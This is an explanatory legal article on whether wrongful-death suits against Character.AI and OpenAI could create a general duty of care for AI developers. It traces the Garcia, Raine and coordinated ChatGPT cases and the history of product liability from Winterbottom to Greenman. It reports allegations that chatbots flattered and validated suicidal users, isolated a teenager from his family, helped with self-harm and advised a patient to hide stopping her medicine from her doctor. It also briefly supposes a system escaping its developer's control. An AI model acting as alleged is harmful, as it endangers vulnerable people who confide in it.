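# Could wrongful-death suits over chatbots create a general duty of care for AI?

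## What is a duty of care, and what would a general one for AI mean?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given group of people. Drivers owe one to other road users, and hosts owe one to their guests. The duty is part of tort law, the branch of civil law that lets injured people sue for compensation. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges have built much of it case by case. A negligence claim, which seeks to hold someone liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, fails if the defendant owed no duty, however careless they were.

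Families of people who died by suicide have sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters. They claim that the companies were negligent and that the chatbots were defective products. If courts agree that the companies owed their users a duty of care, other plaintiffs will ask courts to extend it to people attacked by a chatbot's user, victims of a mass-casualty attack planned with an AI system's help, and anyone harmed by a system that its developer fails to control. A general duty of care for AI would have to cover all of these people.

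### What the plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a man in despair talks to a company's chatbot every night for weeks and tells it that he is thinking of ending his life. The chatbot agrees with his reasons, keeps the conversation going and never points him to help. He dies by suicide, and his parents sue the company.

Parents suing for negligence must establish four things: duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty means that the company owed reasonable care to people like their son. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, drew on older writing about software and reported little doubt that a vendor owes its customer a duty. Kingston treated the standard of care as the harder question: whether it should be that of an ordinary person, a professional or an expert.

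Breach means that the company fell short of the standard. The parents might argue that a reasonable company would have tested long conversations with distressed people, or built the chatbot to end such conversations and refer the person to help. Actual complaints make similar arguments. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI stored extensive data about their son's suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT kept validating them. They also allege that the company failed to warn users that the chatbot's human-like manner encouraged them to substitute it for human support.

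Causation has two parts. The company's failure must have in fact contributed to the death, and California courts ask whether it was a "substantial factor", as Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. It must also be a proximate cause, meaning one connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold the company responsible. The company will answer that the man was ill before he opened the app and that the last decision was his. Kingston thought causation hard to prove where a system only recommends something, because at least one other agent stands between the software and the injury, and much easier where the system acts by itself. Chatbots that only talk to users are in the harder category.

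Damage is easy to show here because a man died. The requirement still matters, because a company that takes a reckless risk but harms nobody ordinarily owes no compensation.

Under strict product liability, the parents would not have to prove that the company was careless, and proof that it was careful would not be a defense. They would have to show that the chatbot is a product, that it had a defect and that the defect caused the death. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of the product, shared by every unit, that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Courts test for one by asking what ordinary users expect or by weighing risks against benefits. Missing warnings can also make a product defective. Plaintiffs usually plead both strict liability and negligence, so that the negligence claims survive if a court decides that a chatbot is a service. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint*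 (2025), filed against OpenAI after the death of their sixteen-year-old son Adam, lists design defect and failure to warn twice, once under strict liability and once under negligence.

### Judges, juries and what binds whom

A judge decides duty, because it is a question of law. Breach usually goes to the jury, as causation often does. In the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), a dispute over an HIV drug, the majority of the California Supreme Court said that courts, not juries, determine whether liability is possible at all. It added that the fact finder should weigh a company's internal deliberations and limited resources when deciding breach. In a suit over a chatbot user's suicide, the judge would ask whether companies that offer chatbots to the public owe care to suicidal users in general, and the jury would ask whether this company behaved reasonably given what it knew at the time. If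 the judge finds no duty, the jury never considers breach.

How much weight a decision carries in later cases depends on which court made it and at what stage. Most court decisions about chatbots so far carry relatively little weight.

A pleading-stage ruling assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the claim may proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let design-defect and failure-to-warn claims go forward in May 2025, and the parties later settled. Lawyers disagree about whether the court decided that the chatbot was a "product". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open, while the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court answered yes. No other court has to follow the ruling, though another judge may find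 its reasoning persuasive.

A verdict binds only the parties, so another jury can decide differently on similar facts. Verdicts still influence companies because they show how much similar claims could cost. The loser may also appeal, and the appellate court's ruling can set a precedent. A settlement sets none, and a defendant that fears a bad precedent can settle to avoid one, so the strongest cases may be the least likely to change the law.

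A published opinion of the California Court of Appeal, the state's intermediate court, binds trial courts throughout the state, but it loses that force if the state supreme court grants review. In January 2024 the court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2024) held that a manufacturer's duty can extend beyond not selling a defective product. Anyone arguing for a wide duty on AI developers could have cited it. Within months the supreme court granted review, and in August 2026 it rejected the result.

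A state supreme court is the final authority on its state's tort law, and federal courts applying that law must follow its rulings. A federal court that is unsure of a state's law can ask that state's supreme court, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.* (2023). The answer doesn't bind courts applying another state's law. In *Kuciemba*, the California Supreme Court discussed rulings under Maryland, Wisconsin and Illinois law and noted that none of them bound it. So a nationwide duty would have to come from Congress or be established state by state.

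The California suits against OpenAI are far from that level. Twelve of them are now coordinated in San Francisco as the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination is an administrative step that doesn't decide who is right. The National Law Review expects the basic legal questions to reach appeal courts before the end of the decade.

### California starts from yes

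Section 1714 of the California Civil Code already makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, so the parents in the example would not have to persuade a California court to create a duty. The core of the rule dates from 1872. The leading case on exceptions is the California Supreme Court's *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest cut the tendons of his hand on a cracked tap handle that his host knew about and had not mentioned. The older law gave social guests little protection, but the court rejected that scheme and held that judges should make no exception to section 1714 "unless clearly supported by public policy".

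It listed seven considerations for deciding when policy does support one:

- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury
- how closely the conduct and the injury are connected
- the moral blame attached to the conduct
- the policy of preventing future harm
- the burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community
- the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance

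These are the Rowland factors. The California Supreme Court stressed in *Kuciemba* that their purpose is to limit an existing duty, not to create one. In California, then, the question for AI is often whether courts will exempt developers from that duty.

The default duty applies to a defendant who created a risk or made the plaintiff's position worse, while a mere bystander generally has no obligation to rescue. Much of the example depends on which of these describes the company. The parents will say that the chatbot's agreeable, never-ending conversation deepened their son's despair, and the company will say that he was already in despair and it merely failed to save him.

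Courts sometimes make exceptions to the duty of care, even for foreseeable harm. In *Kuciemba* a construction worker allegedly caught COVID-19 because his employer ignored a health order, and his wife became seriously ill. The court accepted that section 1714 applied, that the wife's infection was foreseeable and that moral blame favoured a duty. It still found no duty, because every employer in California would become a possible defendant and the plaintiffs could number in the millions. It contrasted an earlier case about asbestos fibres carried home on workers' clothes, where it had kept the duty but limited it to members of the household. AI resembles the asbestos case in that its few developers profit from the risk and know more about it than anyone else, but the people it might hurt are as numerous as in a pandemic.

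The analysis is also "categorical, not case specific", meaning that the judge rules on a whole class of conduct. Much of the dispute will therefore be about how to define the class. A duty covering every company that offers a chatbot sounds as if it would lead to a huge number of claims. A court could well refuse that duty but accept one limited to companies whose chatbot has repeatedly been told that the user is suicidal, because the number of claims would seem manageable.

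*Gilead* is the most recent case to cast doubt on the wide form. The plaintiffs conceded that the drug they took was not defective, but alleged that the company had held back a safer one to protect its profits. The California Supreme Court expressed "substantial doubt" that a manufacturer's duty goes beyond designing, making and marketing products free from defects. It left that question open and held that the Rowland factors justified an exception even if the duty did extend further. It worried that juries would use hindsight to second-guess research decisions that a company had made on thin evidence. One justice dissented.

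The Gilead decision poses little threat to the chatbot suits, because they allege a defect in something already on the market, and the majority said its ruling did not affect ordinary negligent-design claims. It poses a greater threat to a duty covering how developers train or test unreleased systems. But a developer that trains a dangerous system has created the danger itself, whereas Gilead was accused of failing to finish a safer product. Any link between that failure and an injury also depended on clinical trials, regulators and doctors.

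According to the National Law Review, OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its defence as a "software based service". If that argument succeeds, strict liability would not apply, but arguably neither would product law's defect requirement. The plain words of section 1714 would then govern.

Legislators can confirm or limit a duty of care by statute, and they could do either for AI. Section 1714 now states that designing, distributing and marketing firearms is not exempt from ordinary care. It also shields people who serve alcohol from claims over what the drinker does next, with an exception for minors, by treating the drinking and not the serving as the proximate cause.

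### How wide is wide?

A duty of care can be broad in whom it protects, which harms it covers or what conduct it governs, and it can expand in one of these respects without expanding in the others. Four cases involving the same hypothetical developer show how much each kind of expansion would require.

| Case | Whom the duty must protect | Which harm it must cover | Which conduct it must govern |
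|---|---|---|---|
| A user's suicide | The user | One death | Design of a released chatbot, and its warnings |
| A shooting by a user | People who never used the chatbot | Deaths and injuries from a crime | Design, and perhaps cutting off the user or alerting someone |
| An AI-assisted mass-casualty attack | Potentially thousands of strangers | Catastrophic misuse | Testing for dangerous abilities, the decision to release, control of access |
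| A system acting outside its developer's control | Anyone in its path, including other businesses | Loss of control: injury, damage, perhaps purely financial loss | Training, security and internal use, possibly before any release |

Plaintiffs have already filed suits that fall under the table's second row. A woman has sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Two other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* covers an April 2026 ruling that let the suit for his estate run alongside the one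 for hers. Judge Richard Seeborg reasoned that whether the chatbot's design caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused his. He was ruling on parallel lawsuits, not on duty, but his remark fits the table's distinction, since a duty to the son would not imply a duty to the mother.

The last column can grow even when there are few victims. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a complaint by a woman who says she reported a user to OpenAI by name because he was generating false clinical-style reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues. She claims, in part, that the company should not have let him keep his account. That is a duty to manage customers after release, which differs from a duty to design a product well.

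In the third row, a court would be tempted to follow the reasoning in *Kuciemba* because there are so many victims. The plaintiffs could cite the asbestos case in reply. The court there held that the amount of damages owed for past wrongs is no reason to deny a duty, and that the most important burden is the burden of taking care in the first place. For a developer, that might mean some months of testing, weighed against thousands of lives.

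In the fourth row, no criminal comes between the AI system and the victim. Causation may therefore be easier to prove than in the suicide cases, based on Kingston's distinction between systems that recommend and systems that act. But if the system escapes from an internal test, there may be no customer, sale or product on the market for strict liability to apply to. The victim could then sue only in negligence, and would need a court willing to examine what a developer does inside its laboratory.

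## What have the suits against Character.AI and OpenAI alleged, and what have courts decided?

A federal court in Florida has issued the fullest ruling so far on whether a chatbot company owed a duty of care to a user who died, and that case settled before trial. Most of the other suits are against OpenAI in California. By early December 2026, the press had reported no verdict and no ruling on duty in any of them.

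### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her lawyers call it the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

The defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, so she had to treat Garcia's allegations as true when she summarised them in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and spent most of his time on it with characters from *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that were sometimes romantic or sexual. His mother alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He quit his school's basketball team and kept to his room. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed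 anxiety and a mood disorder, and attributed them to social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, wrote to one of the characters again, and died by suicide that day.

Garcia blamed the app's design. Its characters stuttered, displayed the dots that suggest someone is typing, and often claimed to be real people. The app did not check users' ages, and until August 2024 it was rated for children 12 and over. Users could not report a conversation or filter out indecent content.

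She also described the company's origins. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. In 2021 Google turned down their request to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into the text. The two men left and launched Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

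The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Under Florida law, a defendant is not normally liable for someone else's suicide, though a hospital that confines a patient can take on a duty to prevent one. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son but argued that its control over the chatbot was enough. Conway pointed out that she had cited no authority for that.

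Conway then found a duty on another ground. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a case about an underground power cable, the Florida Supreme Court had held that anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must reduce the risk or see that others are protected from it. A later Florida decision requires that the defendant be in a position to control the risk. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough on both points, because her complaint repeatedly claimed that the defendants knew the dangers, and because by releasing the app to the public they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

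That reasoning is broader than the case required. It does not limit the duty to users, children or suicide, so a person attacked by a chatbot's user could cite it almost unchanged. It is also only a few sentences long. Conway did not ask how far the risk extended or how many people might sue, the question that decided *Kuciemba* in California. She relied on the release of the chatbot to the public, so her ruling offers little help to someone harmed by a system that has not been released.

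To show that the defendants knew of the risks, Conway cited, among other paragraphs, those about warnings from Google's own employees. A plaintiff can use a company's internal warnings to prove that the harm was foreseeable, which could matter to any developer with a safety team.

Most of the other claims also survived. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She let Garcia pursue claims for failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, and violation of a Florida statute against exposing children to sexual conduct online. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because she found none of the alleged conduct outrageous enough, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US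 claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

The free-speech group FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties settled before any higher court reviewed the duty ruling and before any jury considered whether the app contributed to Sewell's death. Goldman's commentary on the May 2025 order, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had raised the possibility that intermediate wins like this one offer plaintiffs "false hope". The settlement leaves that open. The defendants preferred paying to continuing, which is compatible with a strong claim, a weak one, or a wish to avoid publicity.

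### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam's death, and amended their complaint in October. Besides the four design and warning claims, they brought a wrongful-death claim for their own loss, a survival action for what Adam suffered before he died, and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. The defendants include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors whom the Raines accuse of rushing the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

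According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by late autumn was telling it about his anxiety. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. His parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him practical help in ending his life.

They attack several features of GPT-4o: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, a tendency to agree with the user, and prompts that kept conversations going. Their most specific allegations are about the written rules that OpenAI gives its models. Until May 2024, they say, those rules required ChatGPT to refuse outright when a user raised self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, under which the chatbot was to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them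 to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content, which still included copyrighted material, to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

The Raines draw their strongest design argument from that comparison. Defendants in design cases usually reply that no safer design was feasible, but the alternative here is a rule that OpenAI had used for almost two years and still applied to song lyrics and books. OpenAI can also point to the same documents, which instructed the model not to encourage or enable self-harm and to offer crisis resources, and a flat refusal has drawbacks for a person who has nobody else to talk to. A jury would have to weigh these points under the risk-benefit test.

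The Raines make two other sets of allegations about what OpenAI knew. Its moderation software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but nothing interrupted the conversations. If that is right, even a duty owed only to users whose danger the company's systems have already detected would cover Adam. The Raines also say that GPT-4o scored 100 percent in a category covering self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it on single questions, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it on longer exchanges. On the day they filed suit, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

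To show that OpenAI hurried, the parents of one teenager cite its preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks. Members of that team allegedly conceded that the testing of GPT-4o had been "squeezed". The parents are using this evidence about catastrophic-risk testing to prove ordinary carelessness, and the duty they assert is much narrower than the evidence might suggest. They say that OpenAI owed reasonable care in design to "all foreseeable users" and that its duty to warn extended to users' families, but their case does not require a duty to strangers.

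Besides money, the plaintiffs want a court order that resembles regulation. It would require age checks, parental consent for minors, automatic termination of conversations about suicide methods, reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms of use. Misuse is a much weaker defence if it was foreseeable, and the Raines allege that it was foreseeable that a lonely teenager would confide in a friendly chatbot. The terms of use may show what OpenAI told its customers, but Adam was a minor, and minors can usually disown contracts. Causation is the most promising defence because a jury could decide that Adam would have died anyway, but under California's test the Raines need only show that the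 chatbot was a substantial factor. All three arguments are mainly about fault and causation, so if a jury accepted them, OpenAI would win without any court having narrowed its duty.

### From one suit to several dozen

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Four concerned deaths, including that of Zane Shamblin, 23, whose parents filed suit on 6 November, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Three living users, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, filed the others, claiming psychological harm.

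Their lawyers asked for a single judge to manage all seven together with *Raine*. They argued that the cases involved the same defendants and model, and they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each. They also noted that there was little appellate authority on harm from chatbots, so separate judges might contradict one another. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her.

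Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for coordination on 3 February 2026. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), he listed twelve suits, which now form Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431). He stayed all of them and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. That postponed any ruling on whether OpenAI owed the people in these cases a duty.

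Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts thirteen suits, but Murphy declined to include one by Taylor Rose Knowlton because the court had no information that her lawyers had given proper notice. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes the remaining twelve as wrongful-death suits, although Madden, Brooks and Irwin are alive. The Adams case, which Fortune (2025) reports was also filed against OpenAI's partner Microsoft, is about harm to someone who was not the user, so the judge in charge of JCCP 5431 will have to consider that claim alongside claims about harm to users.

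The number of suits in the group kept growing. An undated Lanier Law Firm announcement, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, puts it at 19. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports about two dozen at the time of a July 2026 hearing, where plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. Those lawyers have an interest in making the litigation look large. A high count does put pressure on OpenAI to settle, but it is weak evidence that the claims are good, since one favourable ruling can prompt many similar filings.

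The suits filed in October 2026 are more informative because some of their facts differ from those in the earlier cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three of them on 16 October. In two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April, filed the third. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists the legal theories across the three, which include invasion of privacy, manslaughter, and deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide as well as product liability and negligence.

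LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the family's account. Mathias started asking ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy in January 2026, and they say it steered him towards nihilism over three months. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later, and his parents say nobody had alerted them. They also say the police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named the conversations as a contributing factor.

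If the evidence supports those claims, *Habib* avoids OpenAI's two easiest replies. The company could not easily say that the user was already ill, and it could not blame an old model, because it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, weeks before the conversation of 30 March. But the plaintiffs live abroad, as did their son, so OpenAI could dispute whose law applies.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued on 27 October over her death, which was not a suicide. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule, not approved by any doctor, for stopping her seizure medicine and advised her to keep it from her physician. The medical examiner attributed the death to epilepsy. International Business Times UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes that this finding does not establish that ChatGPT caused her death.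 OpenAI called the circumstances heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care.

The Wans' lawyers compare OpenAI's firm rule on copyright with its softer guidance on medical advice. The Raines had made nearly the same comparison a year earlier, although International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* presents it as a novel theory. The kind of harm is new, however. If a court accepts the claim, the duty would cover bad medical advice as well as the encouragement of despair, but it would still be a duty to the person using the product.

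### The federal track

Soelberg's estate filed its own suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December 2025. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it in favour of the Adams case in state court. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court step aside for a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances.

On 13 April 2026, Seeborg refused to halt the federal wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), one of his reasons was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the particular risks the company knew about, and what OpenAI knew about users harming themselves may differ from what it knew about users harming others. On that view, evidence that OpenAI knew some users became suicidal isn't enough to prove that it should have foreseen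 a killing. Lawyers who want to use the suicide cases to establish a broad duty would have to prove the company's knowledge of each type of harm separately.

Seeborg's ruling did not decide the merits. But because of it, a state judge and a federal judge in the same city may each have to decide what OpenAI owed in connection with the same two deaths, and they could disagree.

Other federal suits concern shootings. In April 2026, families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in San Francisco (Michigan Public, 2026). In Florida, survivors and families are suing OpenAI over the attack at Florida State University. OpenAI argued in October that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and by late November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too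 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

### Where the cases stand

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The table covers the Adams case and the main suits over harm to users.

| Case | Court | Harm alleged | Main theories | Status, early December 2026 |
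|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Federal, Middle District of Florida | Suicide of a 14-year-old user | Strict product liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; settled |
| *Raine* | San Francisco Superior Court | Suicide of a 16-year-old user | Strict product liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death | In JCCP 5431; no merits ruling |
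| *Shamblin* and six others from November 2025 | Los Angeles and San Francisco superior courts | Four deaths; psychological harm to three living users | Defective design, failure to warn | In JCCP 5431; no merits ruling |
| *First County Bank* (Adams) | San Francisco Superior Court | Killing of a user's mother | Strict product liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death | In JCCP 5431; no merits ruling |
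| *Lyons* (Soelberg) | Federal, Northern District of California | Suicide of the same user | Much the same as in the Adams case | Stay refused in April 2026; no merits ruling |
| *Habib*, *Hill* and *Works* | San Francisco Superior Court | Suicide of a 15-year-old user; psychosis in two others | Product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, aiding suicide | Filed in October 2026 |
| *Wan* | San Francisco Superior Court | Death of a user who stopped epilepsy medicine | Wrongful death, practising medicine without a licence | Filed in October 2026; joining the coordinated cases |

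*Garcia* is the only one of these cases with a decision on duty. It binds no other court, but it will probably carry the most weight in Florida, where the judge hearing the university shooting suits must apply the same *McCain* rule. A California judge would have to reach any similar result through section 1714 and the *Rowland* factors, which Conway had no reason to discuss.

The next important event in California is likely to be a ruling on a demurrer, the state's version of a motion to dismiss. By early December, the press had reported no such ruling, trial date or appeal. A ruling by the coordination judge could decide the same question for dozens of families at once, but only an appellate decision could set a precedent.

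Murphy designated the First Appellate District of the Court of Appeal to hear any appeals. California's rules make an early appeal more likely if the families lose. If the judge dismisses a family's whole case, the family has a right to appeal. If the judge lets the claims proceed, OpenAI must either wait for a final judgment or ask the appeal court to step in early, which such courts seldom do. The first binding opinion on a chatbot company's duty of care may therefore come from one of the weaker cases.

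## How did earlier product rulings grow into general duties?

In 1842 a person injured by a dangerous product could rarely sue a supplier they had no contract with. By 1969 California's highest court had made manufacturers liable to strangers hurt by a defective car, even if the manufacturer had been careful. Judges, not legislators, made most of that change. That history is the best support for the idea that rulings about chatbots and suicide could widen into a general duty of care for AI.

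### From the mail coach to the motor car

In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a coachman sued the contractor who had supplied a mail coach to England's Postmaster-General and promised to keep it in repair. The coach broke down in August 1840 because of hidden defects, and the accident left the coachman lame for life. He worked for a different contractor, who provided the horses. The Court of Exchequer held that he had no claim because he had no contract with the man he was suing, a relationship lawyers call privity of contract.

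The judges worried mostly about where liability would stop. Lord Abinger feared "an infinity of actions" and said that any passer-by hurt when a coach overturned could sue as well. Baron Alderson said that if the court went one step beyond the parties to the contract, it would have no reason not to go fifty. The defendant's lawyer had warned that every victim of a recent accident on the Versailles railway might sue the maker of the defective axle. An AI developer could make the same argument today, and the California Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *Kuciemba*, the case about the worker's wife who caught COVID-19.

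New York's highest court made an exception ten years later. A doctor had prescribed extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine, for Mary Ann Thomas, and her husband bought a jar with that label from a druggist. It contained belladonna, a deadly poison, and she nearly died. Winchester, the dealer responsible for the label, had sold the jar to an earlier druggist in the supply chain, so the couple had no contract with him. A jury awarded them $800, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852*. In *Thomas v Winchester*, the New York Court of Appeals upheld the award because mislabelling a poison puts human life in imminent danger. Chief Judge Ruggles kept the general rule, though. He wrote that someone who hired a wagon from a later owner could not sue its careless builder if it overturned.

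For the next sixty years, New York judges decided which other products were enough like poison to be treated the same way. They ruled out a balance wheel on a circular saw, whose maker had pointed out its flaw to a buyer who wanted something cheap, and a steam boiler that the buyer had tested for himself. In 1882 they held the builder of a ninety-foot scaffold liable for the death of a painter who fell from it, even though his contract was only with the painter's employer. Later they added bottles of aerated water and a restaurant coffee urn that exploded.

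Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out and hurt when one of its wooden wheels crumbled at eight miles an hour. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier and had not tested it. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals argued that earlier cases had already applied the old principle to products other than poison, including a coffee urn, which nobody thinks of as an instrument of destruction. If those decisions had extended the principle, he wrote, the court was "committed to the extension".

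Cardozo then stated a rule for anything "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made". If the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, the manufacturer must make it carefully. The duty no longer came from a contract. "We have put its source in the law," he wrote.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. He said that at eight miles an hour, a bad wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a horse-drawn carriage, and every court had agreed that carriage makers owed no duty to strangers. He thought the legislature should change the law if it had become outdated. A federal appeals court had reached the same result as Bartlett a year earlier, in a very similar case against Cadillac. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) describes how New York's intermediate judges both helped and hindered the new rule.

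Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor who later became US attorney general, used this series of cases in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) to explain how courts change a rule while applying it, a method he called reasoning by example. A judge sees a resemblance between a new case and an old one, states the rule the old case seems to contain, and applies it to the new one. The rule changes slightly each time because the judge chooses which resemblances matter.

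Levi thought that judges build a legal category by comparing cases, spend years deciding what belongs in it, and drop it once those decisions have left it meaningless. "Imminently dangerous" followed this pattern. Once courts had put a coffee urn in the same category as poison, judges could no longer tell much from the label about which products it excluded, and Cardozo could replace it with a question about foreseeable danger. On this account, MacPherson's win depended on earlier cases about a scaffold, a coffee urn and bottles of carbonated water. The process needs a steady supply of injury cases that reach appeal courts, and injured people will lose some of them, as they did in the cases about a saw and a boiler.

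### From carelessness to defect

MacPherson still had to prove that Buick had been careless. Twenty-eight years later, a California Supreme Court judge proposed dropping that requirement in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut through nerves and muscle. The majority upheld her verdict because the jury could infer negligence without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. Sound bottles do not normally explode when handled carefully, and the company had controlled the filling and inspection.

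Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but thought the manufacturer should be liable whether or not it had been negligent. A manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring, he argued, while the public can't. An injury may ruin the victim, but the company can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. Mass production had left buyers unable to judge what they bought, and advertising had encouraged them to trust products without checking. He also thought courts were already imposing liability without fault in practice, because they let juries find negligence whatever evidence of care the company produced. California already punished sellers of contaminated food without proof of fault, and he saw no reason to treat other dangerous goods differently.

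No other justice joined him. His proposal covered only products in "normal and proper use" whose defects were already present when they reached the market.

New Jersey's supreme court took the next large step sixteen years later, in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth, and his wife Helen was driving it ten days after delivery when the steering failed and she crashed. The printed contract limited the manufacturer's promise to replacing defective parts. The court held that an implied warranty, a promise of basic fitness that the law reads into a sale, protected Helen even though she had not bought the car. It also refused to let the manufacturer escape that warranty through small print that buyers had no real chance to negotiate.

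Warranties are part of sales law, which had rules that could defeat an injured person's claim. William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. Two years later a piece of wood flew out of it and struck him on the forehead. Experts testified that the machine's screws were too weak to hold it together under ordinary vibration and that better fastenings existed. The jury awarded him $65,000. The manufacturer argued that he had waited more than ten months to complain, too long for a buyer under the sales statute.

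In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), Traynor, now writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, held that a notice rule made for merchants did not suit injured consumers and that Greenman did not need a warranty to recover damages. The court ruled that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if it markets a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, and a defect in the product injures someone. Like Cardozo, Traynor presented the rule as one that earlier cases had already reached. He wrote that such liability had started with unwholesome food and spread to other products, including a grinding wheel, a vaccine, hair dye and an airplane. He cited *Henningsen* to show that manufacturers may not define the scope of their own responsibility.

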